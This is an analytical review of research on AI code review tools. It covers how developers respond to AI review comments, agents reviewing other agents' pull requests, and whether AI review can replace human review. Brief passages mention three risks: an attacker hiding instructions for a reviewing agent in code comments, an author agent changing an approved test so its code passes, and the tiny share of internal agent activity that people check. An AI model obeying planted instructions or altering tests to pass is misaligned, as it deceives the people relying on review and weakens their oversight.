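Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that the company's code output per engineer had grown by 200% in a year, which made review a bottleneck. It also reports that the share of Anthropic's own pull requests receiving substantive comments has risen from 16% to 54%. These figures come from the seller and measure how much reviewing takes place, not how many of the comments were right.

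### How developers respond to the comments

Studies of public GitHub projects give very different success rates for AI review comments, partly because they define success differently.

| Comments studied | What counts as success | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 31,073 CodeRabbit comments paired with developers' responses | The developer accepts the comment | 36.4% |
| 53,086 comments by Copilot, Cursor and Codex | A person marks the thread as resolved or says that the problem is fixed | 71% |
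| Code suggestions by AI agents in 300 projects | The suggestion enters the codebase | 16.6% |

CodeRabbit only reviews code. In a sample of 10,191 pull requests from 239 repositories, developers rejected 56.3% of its comments and discussed another 7.3%. Most of the rejected comments were false, redundant or out of scope, or conflicted with what the developers intended. CodeRabbit concentrated on functional problems, but its comments about these were more often invalid than its comments about maintainability.

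In *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*, Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) collected 54,713 comments from 341 Python repositories and left out those that only an AI agent had resolved. Only about 7% of the unresolved comments had a reply, so the reasons for ignoring the rest are unknown. In 470 discussions of unresolved comments, the most common explanations were that the suggestion was wrong or that the developer had written the code that way on purpose. Developers were more likely to resolve comments that included replacement code and less likely to resolve long, complex ones. This pattern may reflect how easy a suggestion is to apply as much as whether it is right.

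The lowest adoption rate for agents' suggestions comes from *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026), which examined 278,790 review conversations. Projects adopted 16.6% of the code suggestions made by agents, compared with 56.5% of those made by people. The gap probably doesn't come from quality alone, because agents made more suggestions, people can save theirs for changes they care about, and an author may need a human reviewer's approval to merge. But the agents' adopted suggestions increased the size and complexity of the code more than people's did.

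### Pull requests that only bots reviewed

Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues (2026), in *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*, studied pull requests written by coding agents. Developers merged 45.2% of those on which only review bots had commented (127 of 281) and 68.4% of those on which only people had commented (804 of 1,176).

This does not show that agent review causes rejection, because nobody assigned the reviewers at random. Maintainers probably spend their time on pull requests they might want to merge. If they ignore the rest, only bots will comment on those, and they will merge less often even if nobody reads the bots' comments.

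The outcomes are also hard to compare. About 20% of the bot-only pull requests were still open, compared with 10% of the human-only ones. Of those merged or closed, 56% of the bot-only pull requests and 76% of the human-only ones were merged. The comparison leaves out pull requests with a formal approval or a request for changes, because no bot-only pull request had either. The bots also include security scanners, one of which commented on 36 of the 98 bot-only pull requests that developers closed without merging. Closing a bad pull request is the right outcome if a bot finds a serious fault in it.

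Chowdhury and colleagues partly blame noisy comments. In 60.2% of those 98 abandoned pull requests, at most 30% of the comments concerned an important problem, according to a keyword search that the researchers checked by hand. They did not analyse the merged pull requests in the same way, so the comments there may have been just as noisy. They acknowledge that correlation does not imply causation. A project could measure the effect of agent review by adding it to a random half of its pull requests.

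### Deployments and experiments in companies

*Automated Code Review In Practice* (Cihan, Haratian and colleagues, 2024) covers a GPT-4-based tool used at the home-appliance company Beko. The study analysed 4,335 pull requests from three projects, 1,568 of them from after the tool was introduced. Pull request authors labelled 73.8% of the tool's comments as resolved, but the average time to close a pull request rose 42%, from 5 hours 52 minutes to 8 hours 20 minutes.

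At Beko, authors labelled a suggestion "resolved" if they had implemented it, and had separate labels for faulty suggestions and for those they did not implement for other reasons. The figure is therefore more informative than a count of closed threads, though it depends on authors labelling suggestions accurately. The increase in closing time is harder to interpret because other things may have changed between the two periods compared, and the trend varied between projects. Beko also began to require the labels after it introduced the tool, which gave authors an extra task. Most surveyed developers saw a minor improvement in code quality.

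*Automated Code Review Using Large Language Models at Ericsson* (Ramesh, Bose and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that the telecommunications company built with inexpensive open-source models such as Llama 2 and Code Llama. The tool gave the model only the changed lines and the method that contained them, so the model could not follow a problem into other files. Nine experienced developers had the tool for 15 days. Four said it saved them time, but only two used it regularly. When asked what was lacking in unsatisfactory reviews, four said the tool sometimes just explained the code, three said it focused on irrelevant areas and two said it got facts wrong.

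Controlled experiments in companies give mixed results. *DeputyDev* (2025) describes an A/B experiment, run by the tool's developers with more than 200 engineers, in which an AI reviewer shortened reviews. *Intuition to Evidence* (2025) reports that review time fell by 23% per pull request and 40% per line of code. Shorter reviews save time, but they could also mean people read the code less carefully because a tool had already looked at it.

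*AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) reports randomised trials of a related tool, which proposes code changes in response to review comments. When reviewers could see these patches, they spent 5.5% more time reviewing each change. In a second trial, the tool showed the patches to code authors but collapsed them for reviewers, and the slowdown disappeared.

*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) surveyed 2,590 people at a large software company. Those who used AI review did not report less difficulty keeping up with the volume of pull requests than those who didn't. This doesn't rule out a benefit, because people with the most to review may be the most likely to use such a tool.

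### What a resolved comment shows

On GitHub, a thread counts as resolved when someone marks it resolved. A developer may do this after fixing the problem, after deciding that the reviewer was wrong, or just to tidy the page. Developers may therefore have rejected some of the 71% of comments that Cynthia and colleagues count as useful.

A change to the code doesn't reliably show that the problem was fixed either. In *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution*, Alenezi (2026) gives the example of a function that reads a quantity and should accept only values above zero. A reviewer points out that it accepts −3.

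| Version | Change | Commented code has changed | Rejects −3 | Rejects −3 and 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | No | No | No |
| 1 | The author reformats the code | Yes | No | No |
| 2 | The author adds a check for negative numbers | Yes | Yes | No |
| 3 | The author moves the check to a helper function and corrects it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | Somebody changes the helper function | Yes | Yes | No |

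Only version 3 is correct, but a program that looks for changes to the commented code would mark the problem as resolved from version 1, and one that tests the reviewer's example would do so from version 2. The last change reintroduces the error without touching the commented code, so the thread would stay closed.

Alenezi tested rules for deciding whether a review concern had been resolved, using 441 concerns in artificial histories of small Python programs. A rule that treated a concern as resolved once the commented line had changed was wrong in 72.9% of the cases where the problem remained. A rule that stopped testing after the first success missed every problem that returned.

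Alenezi's own method, REVAL, reruns the tests for a review concern whenever the code they depend on changes. With tests based only on the review comments, it wrongly marked 13% of the remaining problems as resolved and caught 88.3% of the problems that returned. The histories were built to contain partial repairs and recurrences, so these percentages don't measure how common such failures are on GitHub.

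Anthropic's service closes its own threads if a later review finds that the developer has fixed the problem, and its dashboard counts these closures as feedback. The count therefore depends on a second judgment by a model, and the model may accept an incomplete fix.

Even a perfect record of repairs would not show which defects a reviewer missed. Suppose two tools review the same code, which contains 100 defects. The first makes 30 comments, and 24 of them each lead to the repair of a different defect, for an acceptance rate of 80%. The second makes 140 comments, and 70 of them each lead to the repair of a different defect, for a rate of 50%. The first tool looks better on a dashboard of acceptance rates, but it missed 76 defects, while the second missed 30. To find this out, the team would have to test both tools on known defects or trace later bugs back to the pull requests that introduced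 them.

### Agents reviewing other agents' pull requests

When an agent reviews another agent's code, the two may share blind spots. In *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026) used account names and agents' standard phrases to identify 2.83 million pull requests by coding agents. At least 248,641 of these (8.8%) received a review from an AI product. The quarterly number rose from fewer than 100 in the first quarter of 2025 to about 80,000 in the third.

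The product that wrote the code also reviewed it in 208,145 pull requests, and a different product reviewed it in 45,269. Some pull requests had both kinds of review. Copilot accounts for most of the self-reviewed pull requests, with 166,442. Cursor and Claude Code almost always had their work reviewed by other products. The most common pairing of different products was Codex as author and Copilot as reviewer.

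Zhong and colleagues found only 928 conversations in which an agent reviewed code written by an agent, and in 94% of them the same agent wrote and reviewed the code. They identified who wrote the code by account, so they probably missed agents that open pull requests under a person's name.

Products did not seem to review their own code more leniently. Copilot made an average of 2.35 comments on its own pull requests and 1.49 on those of other products. Devin and Amazon Q showed a similar pattern, while Codex averaged about 0.9 in both cases. However, a few pull requests with many comments accounted for most of the differences, and the products may have worked on different kinds of changes. The type of comment also varied with the product that wrote the code. CodeRabbit classed 35% of its comments on Claude Code's pull requests as suggestions for restructuring code, compared with 10.5% for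 Copilot's, though the code itself may have differed.

The data do not show whether the comments were right or whether a person also reviewed the code. Even if a person was involved, they may not have checked the code separately, since *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites findings that people often steer the agent instead of reviewing its code independently. The data also do not show which models the products used. Two products may run on the same model, and one product may use several, so a review by a different product does not necessarily come from a different model.

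## Whether AI review can replace human review of AI-written code

If one agent writes a pull request and another approves it, the change can reach users without a person reading the code. How much the team loses depends on what a human reviewer would have contributed.

### What human review achieves

Formal code inspection began at IBM. In *Design and Code Inspections to Reduce Errors in Program Development* (1976), Michael Fagan described teams of about four people who studied the code separately, went through it together with a moderator, and later checked the author's corrections. In one insurance program of about 4,400 lines, inspections found 82% of all known errors. The true detection rate may have been lower, since this figure excludes errors nobody noticed.

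In *Comparing the Effectiveness of Software Testing Strategies* (Basili and Selby, 1987), 32 professional programmers and 42 advanced students looked for faults in four small programs by reading the code, testing it against its specification, or writing tests that ran every statement. The professionals found more faults, and found them faster, by reading than by either kind of testing. The students did no better by reading than by testing against the specification. Reading was best for finding faults in the interfaces between parts of a program, and testing against the specification was best for finding faults in control flow.

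*What Do We Know about Defect Detection Methods?* (Runeson, Andersson and colleagues, 2006) surveyed experiments on finding defects by inspection and testing. Reviewers typically found 25% to 50% of the defects, and testers found 30% to 60%. The participants had time set aside for the task and mostly worked on small programs or documents, so a busy developer who skims a large change may find fewer.

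How reviewers read also affects how many faults they find. In *Comparing Detection Methods for Software Requirements Inspections*, Porter, Votta and Basili (1995) had 48 graduate students inspect requirements documents. Students who each looked for a specific class of fault found more than students with a general checklist, who did no better than those with no method. Team meetings brought no net gain, because the teams found about as many new faults as they dropped from members' individual findings.

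Most teams now use a lighter process, in which one or two colleagues comment on a small change before the author merges it. In *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges of Modern Code Review*, Bacchelli and Bird (2013) found that developers and managers at Microsoft said the main reason for review was to find defects. But only about one in seven of the review comments that Bacchelli and Bird classified concerned a defect, usually a small one. Twice as many suggested improvements to the code, and people also valued review for spreading knowledge of the code. At Google, according to *Modern Code Review: A Case Study at Google* (Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues, 2018), review began as a way to make developers write code that others could understand.

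Review also makes a named person responsible for a change. Many open-source projects now accept AI-assisted contributions only with disclosure, human involvement and accountability, according to *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026). An AI reviewer has a fairly low standard to meet in finding defects, but it would also be replacing this accountability.

### Whether agents can meet the goals of review

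In *The End of Code Review* (2026), Monperrus argues that agents should replace mandatory human review of most changes. He argues from three premises: agents can meet every goal of review at lower cost, a process that requires people to approve agent-written code will break down, and human review of routine changes now costs more than it is worth. He presents no new experiment.

To support the claim about capability, Monperrus points out that agents resolve more than 80% of the software issues in SWE-bench and that studies have rated model-written review comments as comparable to human ones. But fixing an issue is a different task from judging someone else's fix, and recent models judged fixes badly in Cuadron and Gupta's experiment. Monperrus himself calls for a controlled comparison of agents and human reviewers on known defects, and says that without it "claims about agent superiority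 or inferiority rest on proxy evidence".

One objection Monperrus considers is that an agent may silently approve a defect it cannot recognise. He replies that several independent agents should have to agree before a change is merged, and that agents should learn to say when they are unsure. Requiring agreement works only if the agents miss different defects. When Monperrus and two colleagues repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment, programs written by different agents failed on exactly the same inputs.

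*Agentic Code Review* (Osmani, 2026) cites an engineer who ran four AI review tools on 146 pull requests. Of the 617 locations that received a comment, 93.4% were flagged by only one tool. This suggests that a second tool adds new findings, but it doesn't show how many of the findings were correct or how many defects all four tools missed.

On knowledge transfer, Monperrus says agents can write explanations and architectural summaries whenever a developer needs them. These could help a newcomer more than a hurried colleague's comment, but developers only learn from them if they read them. He concedes that teams would lose informal conversations and suggests replacing these with pair programming, mentoring and design discussions. Those also take people's time, which he leaves out of his cost comparison.

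Current AI reviewers also focus on fewer goals than human reviewers do. Zhong and colleagues classed over 95% of agents' comments as code improvement suggestions or defect reports, whereas human reviewers also wrote about understanding the code, testing it and sharing knowledge.

A human reviewer may notice that a change conflicts with a system's long-term design or violates users' privacy. Monperrus replies that design documents and product decisions are better places to address these problems. That is reasonable for decisions the team knows it is making. But an agent may introduce an unplanned dependency while fixing a bug, and the pull request may be the first place anyone could see it.

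He compares agent approval with automated tests, which can block a release without a named person being responsible for each result. The comparison is incomplete because a test checks one stated condition, while a reviewer's approval covers the whole change. A company could still make a manager responsible for the review system, but the manager would then be responsible for changes they had never seen.

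An attacker could also hide instructions to the reviewing agent in a comment or other text in the code. Human reviewers don't have this problem, and Monperrus acknowledges that nobody has fully solved it.

### A test on agents' instruction files

*AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026) tested AI reviewers on changes to files such as AGENTS.md, which contain rules for coding agents working in a project. A wrong rule can mislead every agent that reads it, and no compiler or test suite checks for such errors. The researchers collected concerns that human reviewers had raised about pull requests that changed these files, and removed 25 concerns that turned out to be mistaken. They then gave three AI reviewers access to the full repositories and had them review 446 of the pull requests. Two people judged whether each AI review raised the same concerns as the human reviewers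 had.

The table shows how many human concerns each AI reviewer reproduced. The last row includes categories not listed separately.

| Human concern | Number | OpenCode (DeepSeek-v4-pro) | Claude Code (Sonnet 4.6) | Codex (GPT-5.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Something the agent needs is missing | 648 | 27 | 22 | 5 |
| A stated fact is wrong | 199 | 8 | 10 | 6 |
| A command or link does not work | 134 | 6 | 9 | 9 |
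| The content has little value | 146 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| The rule should not exist | 98 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| The file mentions something that never existed | 38 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All concerns | 1,912 | 75 (3.9%) | 62 (3.2%) | 25 (1.3%) |

Together, the three reviewers reproduced 132 of the concerns, or 6.9%. The concerns they missed do not seem to have been mostly trivial. Where the outcome was known, authors acted on 71% of the concerns that all three missed. The method partly explains this share, because the researchers had treated an author's later correction as evidence that a concern was valid.

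The study did not test whether a second human reviewer would also have raised few of the same points. In Kim, Yoon and colleagues' study, human reviewers of scientific papers rarely made the same criticisms as each other. The two studies use different measures, but a low match with one person's comments does not by itself show that an AI reviewer is worse than a human one. A fair comparison of human and AI reviewers would also count the valid concerns that the AI raised and the people missed.

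The test may have further disadvantaged the AI reviewers by running them on old pull requests without web access. In one case, Claude and Codex both said that Java 25 was the latest long-term support version, while the human reviewer had confirmed Java 21. Yang and colleagues call this a fabrication, but Java 25 did become a long-term support release in September 2025, so the AI reviewers may have been wrong only about the date of the pull request. Some of the reviews were also very brief, with almost a third of Codex's under 600 characters. None of the three products ran on the strongest models available by the time of the study in November 2026.

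The 6.9% does not apply to ordinary code. On c-CRAB, a code-review benchmark that Yang and colleagues cite, single tools reached 20% to 32% and four tools together reached 41.5%. On another benchmark, the strongest tool scored 73% to 77%. The benchmarks differ in what they count as a correct finding, so these scores don't show how AI reviewers compare with people. Reviewers also have more to check with code, because they can run the program and compare its output with the tests.

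Part of the weakness probably extends to code. The AI reviewers almost never questioned whether an instruction was worth having or belonged in that file. Somebody has to ask similar questions about code, such as whether a shop needs a new discount function when it already has one, and these can't be settled by checking that the tests pass.

### Whether mandatory human review can last

Monperrus argues that human approval of agent-written code will stop working, for two reasons. Reviewers can't find subtle errors by reading a list of changed lines, so they approve whatever looks right and passes the tests. Agents also produce more code than people have time to read. He cites a 2015 paper for the first reason, which predates coding agents, but newer evidence is relevant to both.

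*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. By April 2026, the company had labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored. Pull request volume had grown 3.1-fold since early 2025, but the number of human reviewers had grown only 1.5-fold.

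The share of pull requests with at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share with a comment written by a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The table combines these shares with the growth in volume. Its figures are approximate because the shares and the volume growth may be measured from different baseline months.

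| For every 100 pull requests at the start | Start | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| With an AI review | 19 | 260 |
| With a human review | 89 | 211 |
| With a written comment by a human reviewer | 39 | 65 |
| With no human review | 11 | 99 |

People therefore reviewed and commented on more pull requests than before, but the number that nobody reviewed grew about ninefold. This supports the claim that human review does not keep pace on its own. The company did have alternatives, though, since it could have limited the number of pull requests or given more people time to review.

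The available quality measures did not get clearly worse. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-authored pull request, developers were no more likely to submit a bug fix to the same repository than a new feature. He and colleagues call the merge rate essentially flat, although they also report a decline from 91% to 85%. But the merge rate is a weak measure of quality when the rules for approval have changed.

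None of these measures counts defects, service failures or code that has become harder to maintain. At April 2026 levels of AI use, bug-fix pull requests per developer had grown 2.6-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests, and the researchers could not tell whether the extra fixes repaired old code or new AI-written code. They found no sign of a sudden drop in quality, but they do not rule out some harm to quality. The company was also an unusually enthusiastic user of AI and did not limit spending on tools. The study compares developers before and after they adopted AI, but its figures on review show a trend at one company, with no control group.

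### How closely people read agent-written code

A recorded human review may involve very little reading. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' pull requests on GitHub in 2025. Approvals rose from 30.1% of reviews in the first half of each person's record to 36.8% in the second half. The average number of comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 in the first tenth of their reviews to 0.79 in the last tenth. Approval of human-written pull requests in the same projects fell over the same months.

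Yu and colleagues think reviewers became less careful out of habit, but they acknowledge that the agents may have written better code, which would also give reviewers less to comment on. The time before a review more than tripled, but that includes time spent waiting, so it doesn't show how long anyone spent reading. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) reports a similar rise in approvals, but it used the same public dataset, so it is not independent confirmation.

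*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) compared agent-written and human-written pull requests in the same GitHub projects. People helped review about 30% of the agent-written pull requests and 31% of the human-written ones. However, only 8% of the reviewed agent-written pull requests had human reviewers alone, compared with 25% of the reviewed human-written ones. About 26% of people's comments on agent-written pull requests were commands to an agent, such as an instruction to fix a formatting error, compared with 1.6% on human-written ones.

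Other results point the other way. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that the share of merged agent-written pull requests without any human review fell from more than 50% in mid-2025 to near the human-written level of about 14% by early 2026. Zhong and colleagues found that people exchanged 11.8% more rounds of comments when reviewing AI-generated code. At He and colleagues' company, people wrote about 9% more comments on AI-authored pull requests than on others by the same author, after the researchers accounted for size.

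Some of the disagreement comes from how people define a reviewer. If a developer asks an agent for a change and then checks the result, the check could count as independent review, because the agent wrote the code, or as an author reviewing their own work. Agarwal and colleagues found that this choice alone determines whether agent-written pull requests receive more or less independent review than human-written ones.

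Some staff at AI companies say they have largely stopped reading code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) quotes the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam as saying, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that people check less than 0.01% of internal agent activity at such companies. That figure mostly concerns monitoring for harmful behaviour, so it doesn't measure how much merged code people review.

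### Whether human review is still worth its cost

Monperrus argues that human review takes as much time as before, while agents leave fewer defects for reviewers to find. He cites the Google study for an estimate that developers spend 10% to 15% of their working hours on review. But the average in the study is 3.2 hours a week, or 8% of a 40-hour week, and the median delay is less than four hours. He also describes agent reviews as instantaneous and deterministic, but Anthropic's service takes 20 minutes on average, and when Song had one model review the same work repeatedly, the reviews differed considerably.

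His conclusion may still hold for many changes. Suppose 5% of pull requests contain a serious defect and an agent reviewer catches 60% of these, leaving defects in 2% of pull requests. If a person then spends 15 minutes on each pull request and catches 30% of the remaining defects, they find one in about 167 pull requests, after nearly 42 hours of reading. This is a poor use of time if a missed defect would take an afternoon to fix, but a good one if a missed defect could result in thousands of customers being charged the wrong amount.

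The result depends heavily on the 30%. A person who tends to notice the same defects as the agent will catch fewer of the ones it missed, and one who notices different defects may catch more. No study described here measured what share of the missed defects a person catches. The calculation also leaves out the value of what the reviewer learns about the code.

Monperrus's proposal keeps people in charge of high-risk changes, new architecture, regulated code for which a named person is legally responsible, and changes whose correctness depends on requirements that no agent has seen. Despite the paper's title, the proposal is closer to dividing review by risk than to ending human review.

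### Ways to divide the work

The table compares four arrangements. A team can use different ones for different parts of its code.

| Arrangement | What people examine | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Full replacement | Nothing before the merge | Agents catch the defects that matter, and the team shares knowledge and assigns responsibility in other ways |
| Human review by risk | Changes that could do serious harm | The team can recognise these changes before anyone reads them closely |
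| Approval of specifications and tests | The intended behaviour | The specification covers what matters, and the tests show whether the code follows it |
| Sampling audits | A selection of finished work | Failures are common enough to appear in the sample, and the team acts on them |

Replacing human review entirely makes most sense when errors do little harm and are easy to reverse. Osmani considers it defensible for a solo developer whose project has no users, if the tests are real. For a team with many users, the evidence does not yet show that agents catch enough of the defects that matter.

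*Human review by risk* saves effort only if the team can sort changes by risk without much work. For a configuration change, Osmani suggests an automated check and a glance. For a change to payments, he suggests tests, two different AI reviewers, a security check and review by a person who knows the system. He has agents sort incoming pull requests by risk but makes the merge decisions himself.

The size of a code change is a poor guide to its risk. Changing "more than 100" to "at least 100" in the discount function alters only a few characters, but it gives every order of exactly 100 euros the wrong price. Suppose 50 of 1,000 changes are dangerous, and a sorting agent sends 90% of the dangerous changes and 20% of the others to people. They read 235 changes instead of 1,000, but five dangerous ones get no human review.

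With *approval of specifications and tests*, the human effort comes before the agent writes the code. Osmani describes Kun Chen, a former Meta engineer who ships about 40 pull requests a day and has largely stopped reviewing code. Chen writes detailed plans, has 20 to 30 agents carry them out, and runs an automated check before each merge. He works alone, so he doesn't have to keep a team informed about the code.

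This arrangement suits the discount function because the shop knows what its prices should be. It would have caught the error in the median function only if somebody had known about the −1 entries in the log. The team also has to stop the author agent from changing an approved test to make its code pass.

People may not read specifications any more carefully than code. Like specifications, agents' instruction files are written in plain language, but more than 70% of the changes to these files that Yang and colleagues examined received no substantive review. In 69% of cases, the change was part of a larger pull request, where reviewers could easily overlook it.

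*Sampling audits* can test whether people understand the work, as well as checking the code. Bodkin and colleagues propose *comprehension audits*, in which independent auditors choose a piece of AI research and have the people responsible explain it without help from an AI. At least one of those people must understand each important part. If nobody understands a part, the company stops releasing anything that depends on the work until the problem is fixed. No leading AI company seems to have tried this yet.

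If a share f of the work would fail an audit and the auditors choose n pieces at random, the probability of finding at least one failure is 1 − (1 − f)^n. A 99% chance of finding one takes 17 audits if the failure rate is 25%, and 90 if it is 5%. Audits are therefore good at revealing that a team has generally stopped understanding its work, but much worse at finding rare failures.

Human review of a sample of the code can also miss serious defects. Suppose 1% of merged changes contain a serious defect, and people read 50 randomly chosen changes and notice half of the serious defects in them. They will find no serious defects about 78% of the time, so a clean sample would be weak evidence that the rest is safe. Even a successful audit leaves defects in the changes that nobody selected.

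Sampling can also test whether another arrangement is working. In the example of review by risk, 765 changes went through without human review, and five of them were dangerous. If people later read 100 of the 765 at random, they have about an even chance of finding at least one of the five and learning that the sorting agent needs correction.
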